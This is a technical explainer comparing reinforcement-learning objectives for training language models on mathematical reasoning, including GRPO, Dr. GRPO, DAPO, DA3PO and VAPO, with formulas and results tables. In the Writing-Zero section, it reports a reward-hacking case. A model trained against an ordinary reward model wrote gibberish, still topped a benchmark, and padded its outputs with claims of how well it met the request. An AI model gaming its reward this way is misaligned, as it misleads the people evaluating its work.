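Suppose the policy writes a group of 16 responses, of which 4 are right, and the reward is +1 for a right response and −1 for a wrong one. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero. If a share $p$ of the group is right, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right response and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. These values depend only on $p$, so rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages.

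GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective. It averages over the tokens of each response, then over the responses, and subtracts a KL penalty:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,\,t}\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\Big].$$

The sum runs over every token $t$ of every response $i$. Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $d_{i,t}$ is the $k_3$ estimate of the divergence from the reference policy at token $t$.

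The group average estimates the value of the prompt but not of later states, so a useful step in a wrong answer gets the same −0.58 as the error that follows it. The useful step still becomes more probable over many samples if it occurs more often in correct responses than in wrong ones. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it, so tokens in different steps of a response can get different advantages.

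DeepSeek's own GRPO run differed from later ones in several ways. It started from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model and used a reward model, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and 64 responses per question, each of at most 1,024 tokens. It made only one gradient step per batch, so clipping never took effect. The trained model solved 88.2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 51.7% of the competition problems in MATH.

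### The objection to GRPO's two divisions

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) argues that GRPO introduces two biases by dividing by the response's length and by the group's standard deviation.

Dividing by length spreads a response's advantage over its tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token carries −0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.000058 when it is 10,000 tokens long. Per token, training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it reinforces short right answers more than long ones. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, response length rose steadily, and many readers took this as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the growth may come from this length bias.

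They found the same division in several popular open implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that developers carried it over from pretraining, where every context has the same length and the division does no harm.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. The table compares three groups of 16 responses, with rewards of +1 and −1. The totals add up the advantages of all 16 responses, ignoring their signs:

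| Right answers | Advantages with the division (right / wrong) | Total | Advantages without it (right / wrong) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 16 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 16.0 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 16.0 |
| 4 of 16 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 13.9 | +1.50 / −0.50 | 12.0 |
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 / −0.26 | 7.7 | +1.88 / −0.13 | 3.8 |

The division doubles the weight of a question with one right answer or, by symmetry, one wrong answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the one response that differs from the rest, but the whole group still counts for only about half as much as an evenly split group.

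Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") leaves out both divisions. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that it stopped wrong answers from growing longer during training without reducing accuracy. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. A small independent test in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) supports leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to express its uncertainty in numbers, and dropping that division raised its score by 0.06 on average.

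*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three methods by how they use the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it and Dr. GRPO does not. DAPO divides by it too, but discards groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong, where the standard deviation is zero.

### The DAPO objective

DAPO grew out of a disappointing result. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO and scored 30 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same base model. They blamed entropy collapse, noisy rewards and unstable training, and changed the objective to

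$$J_{\text{DAPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})A_i\big)\Big],$$

$$\text{subject to } 0 < \text{number of right responses} < G.$$

The advantage $A_i$ is the same as in GRPO. The formula shows three of DAPO's four changes: separate upper and lower clipping limits, a condition on the number of correct responses, and division by the total number of tokens in the group. The fourth change adds a length penalty to the reward. DAPO also removes the KL term, so it has no reference policy.

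### Clip-higher

In early runs with PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly, and some groups consisted of nearly identical responses. The DAPO paper attributes this partly to the upper clipping limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restricts unlikely tokens, which might open a new line of reasoning, more than tokens the policy already prefers. In the paper's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

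DAPO sets $\epsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28 and leaves $\epsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2. The token at 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128. This small change compounds, so if every batch raises the token's probability to the limit, it passes 0.5 after 16 batches instead of 22.

The team kept the lower limit because widening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero, which would reduce variety. Raising the upper limit has a drawback, since it gives the same extra room to tokens that appeared in correct responses by chance. *DAPO* also warns that very high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetition, although a slow rise in entropy accompanied better results.

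### Dynamic sampling

When all 16 responses to a prompt are correct, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The prompt takes up space in the batch but adds nothing to the gradient. If the policy has a 95% chance of solving a prompt on each attempt, all 16 responses are correct 44% of the time. At 99%, this rises to 85%. As the policy improves, fewer prompts contribute and the gradient becomes noisier.

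DAPO drops every prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, then samples new prompts until the batch is full. As a result, the policy writes many responses that training never uses. The DAPO paper reports that this hardly affected overall training time, because a few very long responses usually determine how long generation takes and the run needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy.

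### Token-level loss

GRPO gives each response the same total weight, whatever its length. DAPO gives each token in a group the same weight. For a group of two responses, one with 100 tokens and one with 10,000, the weights are:

| | Each token of the short response | Each token of the long response | Share of the short response | Share of the long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 50% | 50% |
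| DAPO | 0.000099 | 0.000099 | 1% | 99% |

With GRPO's weighting, the policy learns little from each step of a good long solution, and long stretches of repetition or gibberish are barely penalized. DAPO reports that entropy and response length rose in an unhealthy way until the weighting was changed.

As a side effect, long responses dominate the update. A 10,000-token response that reaches the right answer by luck now counts 100 times as much as a careful 100-token one. Length also matters between groups, since a token in a group of long responses is divided by a larger number, and so gets less weight, than a token in a group of short ones. Dr. GRPO avoids this difference between groups because its objective, as given in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, does not divide by length.

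### Overlong responses

Training cuts off responses at a maximum length. A response cut off before it gives its answer counts as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound. The DAPO team first tried overlong filtering, which leaves cut-off responses out of the loss. This made training much more stable and raised accuracy.

They then added a gradual penalty to the reward. With a maximum length of $L_{\max}$ and a penalty zone of $L_{\text{zone}}$ tokens before it, the penalty is

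$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{zone}} \\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{zone}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{zone}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{zone}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[2pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max}. \end{cases}$$

DAPO uses a maximum length of 20,480 tokens and a penalty zone of 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens. A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone and loses 0.5, so a correct response of that length gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

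If this happens to one of the four right responses in the group of 16, its advantage falls to +1.26, while those of the other three rise to +1.87. Training still reinforces the long answer, but less than the shorter ones. As a side effect, a right answer to a problem that needs 19,000 tokens of reasoning earns less reward than a right answer to one that needs 5,000.

### The set-up and the AIME results

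The DAPO team trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on 17,000 math problems with integer answers. The team rewrote problems that had other kinds of answers. For example, one problem's answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, so the new version gives the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k + m + n$, which is 19. Each batch had 8,192 responses, 16 for each of 512 prompts. The team split each batch into 16 minibatches of 512 responses and took one gradient step on each.

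They added the changes one after another:

| Run | AIME 2024, avg@32 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + clip-higher | 38 | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 8 |

The final score beat DeepSeek's 47 with half as many training steps. However, compute per step varies, and dynamic sampling increases it by generating more text.

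The table cannot show how much each change contributes, because each gain depends on what the team had already added. Suppose two changes fix the same fault and either alone would add 6 points. The one added first gets credit for all 6, and the other appears useless. If two changes help only in combination, the later one gets all the credit. The team tested only one of the 120 possible orders for the five changes. Dynamic sampling's gain of 8 points is its effect on a system that already had the other four changes.

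The smaller gains could also be due to chance. Two points is 0.6 of a problem on a 30-problem test, and *DAPO* reports no repeated runs, although it warns that small differences in initial conditions can lead to large differences in results. The team says it kept the token-level loss, despite its gain of 1 point, mainly because it makes training more stable.

### Testing the changes separately

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested such techniques one at a time. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both the pretrained versions and the aligned ones, which had already gone through the developer's later training stages. Each run used 5,000 easy, medium or hard mathematics problems, 8 responses per prompt and, by default, at most about 8,000 tokens per response. The results depended heavily on the starting model:

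| Technique | Pretrained start | Aligned start |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-higher | Little effect on entropy, sometimes lower accuracy | Slower loss of entropy, higher accuracy |
| Token-level loss | Faster learning and higher accuracy | Usually worse than averaging by response |

The result for clip-higher appears to conflict with DAPO, which used it on a pretrained model. A likely reason is the number of gradient steps per batch. In these tests, the pretrained models had a clipping rate of only about 0.003, so raising the limit could have little effect. Each update appears to have used the whole batch of 1,024 responses. DAPO takes 16 steps per batch, so the policy moves further from the one that generated the responses, and more tokens reach the limit.

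For the aligned models, the tests support the DAPO team's explanation of why clip-higher works. With an upper limit of 1.2, clipping most often affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can begin a new step in an argument. At 1.28, it affected fewer tokens, mostly common ones such as "is", "the" and commas. The usual limit of 1.28 was best for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model did best at 1.32, the highest limit tested.

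Overlong filtering helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens and much less with 20,000. At the longer limit, many of the cut-off responses were endless repetitions, so filtering them protected little useful reasoning. This does not fit well with DAPO's 6-point gain, which came at a limit closer to 20,000. The DAPO team's policy may have produced more solutions that were long but sound.

*Tricks or Traps?* also provides evidence on the dispute over dividing by the standard deviation. On easy problems, nearly all responses soon earned the same reward, so the standard deviation became tiny and dividing by it made the updates too large. On hard problems, the division made little difference. The best variant subtracted the group's mean reward but divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This divides every question's advantages by the same number, so it removes the difficulty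 bias much as Dr. GRPO does.

Lite PPO combines this variant with the token-level loss and, despite its name, has no value model. It beat both GRPO and the full DAPO on the pretrained models. On the smaller one, GRPO and DAPO collapsed soon after peaking. The result suggests that DAPO's other parts are not always necessary, but it comes from one model family and from shorter responses than DAPO was designed for.

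DAPO and GRPO also affect response length differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues say that GRPO makes responses too long, while Lian found that it made them too short. Both can happen because GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which favours short right answers and long wrong ones. Responses should therefore get shorter when the policy is mostly right and longer when it is mostly wrong. In Lian's runs, the token-level loss gave longer responses than GRPO, but they were not necessarily more accurate.

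### What dynamic sampling costs

Dynamic sampling gave the largest gain in DAPO's table, but Lian found that it did not help. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the number puzzle Countdown with 8 responses per prompt. Dynamic sampling added more than 25% to the time per step. Accuracy stopped improving after about 75 steps, while the run without it went on improving. The best results came from DAPO with dynamic sampling switched off. The table gives accuracy in percent on grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and two sets of general reasoning tasks:

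| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

Lian explains the result by saying that dynamic sampling can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. DAPO's rule does not do this, because it keeps or drops a prompt's whole group of responses, and every group it keeps contains at least one correct response. Either Lian's explanation is wrong or the software applied a different rule, so the result is weak evidence against dynamic sampling as DAPO defines it.

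The extra sampling that dynamic sampling requires is better established. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on a model that combines text and images, says that dynamic sampling typically requires three times as many samples as the batch can use. It proposes a faster method, which samples one batch, drops the prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong, and fills part of the gap by reusing the remaining prompts with the highest success rates. This gives extra weight to the easier problems. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method cut the average time per step from 928 to 437 seconds, and accuracy continued to rise.

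### Hard prompts

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite emphasis in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They start from a theorem about dynamic sampling. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and fails with probability $q = 1-p$, dropping the all-right and all-wrong groups multiplies the average advantage of right responses by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ and that of wrong responses by $1/(1-q^{G-1})$.

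For a hard prompt with $p = 0.1$, the factors are 1.00 and 1.92 with 8 responses, and 1.00 and 1.26 with 16. Gan and colleagues conclude that dynamic sampling makes the policy learn to avoid the wrong answers it has seen on hard prompts, when it should be learning from the rare right ones.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Dynamic sampling does not change the advantage of any response it keeps. The average for wrong responses rises only because the filter removes wrong responses whose advantage was zero. In every remaining group, the advantages of right and wrong responses still sum to zero, as in GRPO.

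*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) offers a better reason to strengthen rare right answers. It shows that a group that contains a right answer tends to overstate the policy's success rate on a hard prompt. If the true rate is 2%, a right response should have an advantage of $\sqrt{0.98/0.02} = 7$. But in a group of 8 with at least one right response, the measured rate is at least 1/8, so a right response's advantage is at most $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$. Dividing by the standard deviation does not correct this underestimate.

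Gan and colleagues' method, DA3PO, doubles the advantage of a right response when fewer than half of its group are right. In the example with 4 right answers out of 16, the right responses get +3.46 and the wrong ones keep −0.58. The team trained pretrained Qwen3 models on DAPO's 17,000 problems with 16 responses per prompt and at most 4,000 tokens per response. They compared DA3PO with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for a whole response. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests:

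| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GRPO | 33.7 | 37.7 |
| DAPO | 34.6 | 41.5 |
| GSPO | 34.6 | 41.9 |
| DA3PO | 39.6 | 46.9 |

These runs also serve as a replication of DAPO, which beat GRPO by 0.9 points on the smaller model and 3.8 on the larger one. On AIME 2024 alone, its lead was 3.7 and 6.0 points, much smaller than the 20 points in the original experiments, where responses could be five times as long.

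DA3PO beat DAPO by about 5 points when it doubled the advantage of right answers on hard prompts, and by 1.8 to 4.4 points when it multiplied that advantage by 1.5 or 2.5. The share of problems solved at least once in several attempts also rose, so the policy was not just repeating a few solutions more reliably. But Gan and colleagues report no run that doubles the advantage of right answers on easy prompts as well, so the benefit could come from reinforcing right answers more strongly in general. They also chose the best checkpoint of each run and used AIME 2024, one of the seven tests, to monitor training.

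### DAPO after supervised fine-tuning

DAPO's runs used neither an SFT model nor a reference policy. The lack of SFT may have mattered less than it seems, because Qwen's pretrained models seem to answer questions without it. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave several pretrained models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding instructions. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the models tested. The researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, which would make these models resemble fine-tuned ones. They did not test the 32-billion-parameter model that DAPO used.

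The DAPO team also says that its model almost never checked its own reasoning early in training and began to do so later. In the experiment above, however, Liu, Chen and colleagues found such checking in nearly all the pretrained models they tested, so reinforcement learning may have made an existing behavior more frequent.

*Yuan3.0 Flash* reports the clearest result from an SFT start. Reinforcement learning with DAPO's length penalty raised a fine-tuned 40-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.5 to 46.4 on AIME 2024 and from 83.2 to 89.1 on MATH-500. The average response on AIME stayed at almost 14,000 tokens because DAPO's penalty acts only near the maximum length. Training with a different reward, which scored how soon a response stopped rechecking a right answer, gave an AIME accuracy of 47.9 with an average of about 7,500 tokens.

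Yuan3.0 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some parts of its network for each token. Its developers found that DAPO was unstable on large mixture-of-experts models. The gradients fluctuated, then grew sharply, and training collapsed. They therefore restricted each update to the 20% of tokens where the policy's entropy was highest. For tokens with a negative advantage, they also used only the clipped term, so the gradient is zero whenever the ratio leaves the permitted range on either side. This is stricter than dual clipping, because training on the batch can no longer lower such a token's probability once it has risen by more than the upper limit allows. With both changes, the gradients stayed small and training remained stable.

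Aligned models gained much less in *Tricks or Traps?*, where further training raised accuracy by about 2%. Those models had already been through extensive training, while the fine-tuned Yuan model still failed more than two thirds of its AIME attempts. The gain from DAPO-style training after SFT therefore seems to depend on how much room for improvement the earlier training left. None of these experiments compares DAPO on the same model with and without SFT, so they don't show whether fine-tuning first helps or hurts.

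### Tasks without a checkable answer

DAPO's filter relies on a verifier to mark responses correct or incorrect. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted group comparison and dynamic sampling to creative writing, where no such verifier exists. The judge is a language model trained to read two texts, write a critique and score each text from 0 to 10. The policy writes a group of responses to each request, and one of them, chosen at random, serves as the reference. A response gets an advantage of +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise, with no further normalisation.

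A very good or very bad reference would give almost every response the same advantage. Jia and colleagues therefore drop a request when the wins and losses are too uneven, keeping a group of 16 only if between 4 and 12 responses win. This is stricter than DAPO's filter, which would keep a group with a single win.

They trained two models this way, one from the pretrained Qwen3-32B and one from their own SFT model. For comparison, they trained the same two models using GRPO and an ordinary reward model. The table gives scores on their own test set, from a separate reward model that agreed closely with human judgements:

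| Starting model | Before training | GRPO with a reward model | Group comparison with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.23 | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| SFT | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.93 |

The pretrained model almost caught up with the fine-tuned one, which suggests that SFT is not essential for this method. When trained with the ordinary reward model, the pretrained model began to write gibberish, yet it scored highest on WritingBench, a public test. It also added an average of 417 tokens explaining how well its text met the request, compared with 58 for the model trained with the judge.

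Human readers confirmed part of the improvement. Over 166 requests, they preferred the final model to its SFT starting point 47 times, preferred the starting point 13 times and found no difference 106 times. The final model's lead over the SFT model trained with GRPO and the ordinary reward model was small enough to be chance, with 28 wins, 18 losses and 120 ties. Jia and colleagues changed both the source of the reward and how advantages were computed, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

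Dynamic sampling also limited how good the judge could become. Jia and colleagues trained it with GRPO on pairs of texts that people had ranked, and used DAPO's dynamic sampling to drop the pairs that the judge always or never ranked correctly. Late in training, this removed more than 95% of the pairs, so filling one batch took over 20 batches' worth of sampling, and they had to stop before the judge's accuracy levelled off.

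## VAPO: repairing the value model for long reasoning

VAPO keeps the value model that DAPO drops and adopts two of DAPO's changes to the policy update. *VAPO* argues that a value model ultimately allows better results if developers can train it reliably. One wrong step can spoil a long solution, and a value model can show where the chance of success fell. It also applies what it has learned from earlier prompts to new ones, whereas a group average uses only the responses to one prompt.

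### Seven changes to PPO

The VAPO team started from an ordinary PPO run and made seven changes:

| Change | Ordinary PPO run | VAPO | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | Value model starts as a copy of a reward model | The copy first gets 50 steps of pretraining | VC-PPO |
| Decoupled GAE | λ = 0.95 for the value target | λ = 1 for the value target | VC-PPO |
| Length-adaptive GAE | λ = 0.95 for the policy | λ for the policy rises with response length | New |
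| Clip-higher | Ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.2 | Ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.28 | DAPO |
| Token-level loss | Every response has equal weight | Every token has equal weight | DAPO |
| Imitation loss | None | Weight of 0.1, on correct responses only | Self-imitation learning |
| Group sampling | 8,192 prompts with 1 response each | 512 prompts with 16 responses each | GRPO |

Self-imitation learning, a 2018 method, trains a system to repeat its own past successes. VAPO's list of techniques does not include DAPO's dynamic sampling or length penalty.

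With these changes, the policy maximises

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\hat{A}_{i,t}\big) \;+\; \frac{\mu}{\sum_{i \in C}|y_i|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

The first part is a clipped objective like DAPO's, but the advantage $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ comes from GAE and varies by token. This part also divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, whereas DAPO's formula divides by the number in a group. A token's weight therefore does not depend on the length of the other responses to its prompt. The second part is the imitation loss with its sign reversed. $C$ is the set of correct responses in the batch, and $\mu$ is 0.1.

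It is unclear how much VAPO relies on a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* says VAPO includes one in each token's reward. The VAPO paper's background section gives an objective with such a penalty, but the training details do not mention a coefficient for it.

### A λ that depends on response length

The weights that GAE gives to the current and later changes in predicted reward sum to $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly the number of tokens over which later changes still count. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the sum is 20 tokens, a fifth of a 100-token response but only 0.2% of a 10,000-token one. The VAPO team considers a fixed λ too noisy for short responses and too biased for long ones. They therefore make the sum proportional to the length $l$ of the response:

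$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, the sum is always 5% of the response, and λ is $1 - 20/l$. The table shows how much weight the final reward has in a token's advantage:

| Response length | VAPO's λ | Weight at the first token | Weight 5% before the end | The same with λ fixed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
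| 100 tokens | 0.8 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 400 tokens | 0.95 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.998 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.37 | 7 × 10⁻¹² |

Compared with a fixed λ of 0.95, VAPO relies more on the value model in responses shorter than 400 tokens and less in longer ones. The higher λ makes long responses less sensitive to local errors in the value model's predictions. If the true advantage is +0.10 and the predictions are 0.3 too low for the next 100 tokens, the estimated advantage is −0.20 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and +0.05 at $\lambda = 0.998$. If the error lasted 2,000 tokens, the estimate at $\lambda = 0.998$ would still fall to −0.19.

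The final reward nevertheless barely reaches the beginning of a response. For a long one, its weight at the first token is

$$\lambda^{l-1} \approx \Big(1 - \frac{20}{l}\Big)^{l} \approx e^{-20} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}.$$

With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95, the corresponding weight for 10,000 tokens is about $10^{-223}$, though both weights are zero in practice. Halfway through a response, VAPO's weight is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, and it exceeds one half only in the last 3.5% of the tokens. The advantages of early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the value model. The final reward affects them mainly through the value model's training targets, which use $\lambda = 1$.

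Wei and colleagues derived the general form of this weight, $e^{-1/\alpha}$. They tested PPO with α at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, which gives weights of 0.00005, 0.14 and 0.51. Even at the lowest α, PPO relied on the value model less than VAPO does.

Relying this heavily on the value model's predictions helps only if they are good. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), lowering λ from 0.99 to 0 reduced ordinary PPO's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 17.3% to 11.5%. With a value model from the paper's own method, in-context value learning, the same change raised accuracy from 16.6% to 29.3%.

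Making λ depend on length also creates a bias that a perfect value model would not remove, because the length of a response can depend on whether it succeeds. Suppose a token leaves the chance of success at 50%, so its true advantage is zero, and the outcome becomes clear 100 tokens later. Successful responses end after 400 tokens, while failed ones run to 10,000. The token's estimated advantage is $0.5 \times 0.95^{100} = 0.003$ after a success and $-0.5 \times 0.998^{100} = -0.41$ after a failure, an average of −0.20. An alternative token with the same chance of success would average zero if its successful and failed responses were equally long. Training would then favour the alternative even though it is no more likely to lead to success. With a fixed λ and a perfect value model, both tokens would average zero.

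The formula also fails for very short responses. At 20 tokens λ is zero, and below that it is negative. Wei and colleagues set λ to zero in such cases. Long reasoning rarely produces responses this short, but a policy that has collapsed into answering without reasoning might.

### Imitating correct responses

Most responses to hard problems are wrong, and the policy learns slowly when its training signal mostly comes from mistakes. VAPO therefore adds an SFT-style loss on the model's own correct responses, which raises the probability of every token in them.

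The size of this push depends on how rare correct responses are. At the first gradient step on a batch, when every probability ratio is 1, the imitation loss has the same effect as adding a bonus to the advantage of each token in a correct response:

$$\text{bonus} = \mu \times \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{\text{tokens in correct responses}}.$$

The bonus is 0.125 if correct responses contain 80% of the tokens, 0.4 if they contain 25%, and 10 if they contain 1%. By comparison, GAE advantages lie between −1 and 1 when rewards are 0 or 1 and value predictions stay between 0 and 1. The imitation loss can therefore dominate the update when correct responses are very rare.

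Apart from its scale, this loss gives the plain REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline. It brings back some of the noise that the value model is meant to remove, but it also gives the first token of a correct response as much credit as the last, without using the value model. This may help compensate for the tiny weight of $e^{-20}$ in GAE, although the VAPO paper justifies the loss only as a better use of scarce correct answers.

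However, the bonus also rewards mistakes in responses that reach the right answer. Suppose the policy makes an arithmetic slip, corrects it later and still gets the right answer. The value model might give the slip an advantage of −0.2. With a bonus of 0.4, the total is +0.2, so the update makes the slip more likely. The imitation loss also has no clipping, so it keeps raising a token's probability after the ratio has passed 1.28.

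### Several responses per prompt

PPO can use a single response per prompt because its value model provides the baseline, but the VAPO team found that sampling each prompt repeatedly helped. In batches of 8,192 responses, 16 responses to each of 512 prompts worked better than one response to each of 8,192 prompts. The team attributes this to the contrast between right and wrong answers to the same problem.

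The evidence on this point is mixed. Wei and colleagues measured how closely PPO's gradient estimates matched the true gradient on simulated control tasks. With 4,096 rollouts per update, one rollout per starting state was best or close to it. Language models may behave differently, since the value model can learn which steps separate success from failure by training on several responses to the same prompt.

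A value model also makes dynamic sampling less important, because a prompt can contribute to the update even when all 16 responses to it are correct. If the value model predicted only a 90% chance of success, those responses can still have positive advantages.

### Results on AIME

Starting from the same pretrained Qwen2.5-32B as DAPO, VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024 within 5,000 gradient steps, compared with 50 for DAPO and 5 for ordinary PPO. It reached DAPO's score in 60% as many steps. At 16 gradient steps per batch, 5,000 steps is about 310 batches, or 2.6 million responses.

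Training in fewer steps does not necessarily take less compute. VAPO trains a second large network at every step, while DAPO generates extra responses and discards some of them. The VAPO paper does not compare the two methods' GPU-hours.

VAPO's training appears stable: three runs all peaked between 60 and 61, none crashed, and the training curves were smoother than DAPO's. Three runs are better evidence than DAPO's single reported result, but they are too few to show that crashes are rare. The peaks also slightly overstate accuracy, because each is the highest of a run's repeated scores on the test itself.

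VAPO's three runs were consistent, so its score is unlikely to be luck. DAPO's score of 50 is less certain. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), ByteDance's report on a later model, warns that two reinforcement-learning runs can differ by as much as 10 points. VAPO's lead is the same size, so measuring it accurately would require repeated DAPO runs.

The VAPO paper also counts its model's longer responses as a strength, arguing that longer responses usually come with better reasoning. But the token-level loss gives long responses more weight, so an increase in length is not by itself evidence of better reasoning. Late in training, VAPO's entropy fell below DAPO's. The VAPO team acknowledges that this may limit exploration, but considers it an acceptable trade-off for stability because the final score did not seem to suffer. The lower entropy might have hurt performance in a longer run.

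All these results come from one laboratory, one base model and one mathematics test. The VAPO paper says that its techniques also work for programming, but gives no programming scores. Wei and colleagues point out that the comparison used only one batch size, 512 rollouts per update.

### What each part contributes

The VAPO team removed each change in turn and left the other six in place:

| Removed part | AIME 2024, avg@32 | Drop from 60 |
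|---|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11 | 49 |
| Decoupled GAE | 33 | 27 |
| Length-adaptive GAE | 45 | 15 |
| Clip-higher | 46 | 14 |
| Token-level loss | 53 | 7 |
| Imitation loss | 54 | 6 |
| Group sampling | 55 | 5 |

The drops add up to 123 points, but the seven changes together raised the score by only 55, so their effects must depend on one another. Without value pretraining, for example, the policy collapses as in ordinary PPO, and the other six changes can do little. The 49-point drop from removing value pretraining therefore includes most of what those six contribute to the full system, and value pretraining alone would not necessarily add 49 points to ordinary PPO.

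Four of the seven reduced versions scored below DAPO's 50, so VAPO's lead depends on length-adaptive GAE and clip-higher as well as the two repairs from VC-PPO. The three smallest drops, of 5 to 7 points, are harder to interpret because *VAPO* reports repeated runs only for the full system, and drops of this size are within the variation that *Seed1.5-Thinking* describes.

Removing length-adaptive GAE lowers the score by 15 points, but the gain could come from adapting λ to each response or simply from using a higher λ on long responses. For a response of 10,000 tokens, the change raises λ from 0.95 to 0.998. A run with λ fixed at 0.998 would help to separate the two explanations, but the VAPO paper does not report one. It also does not report a run with the policy's λ set to 1, although Hu and colleagues had reached 48.1 that way with the same base model.

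### Independent tests

Researchers at Tencent ran the missing comparison with λ = 1 on a smaller model. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO's 17,000 problems, with 8 responses per prompt and at most 8,192 tokens per response. Both PPO versions used value pretraining and differed only in the policy's λ. The table gives accuracy in percent:

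| Test | GRPO | PPO, λ = 1 | PPO, length-adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.4 | 34.8 | 35.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 25.4 |
| AMC | 74.1 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| BeyondAIME | 15.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Average | 38.1 | 38.8 | 38.9 |

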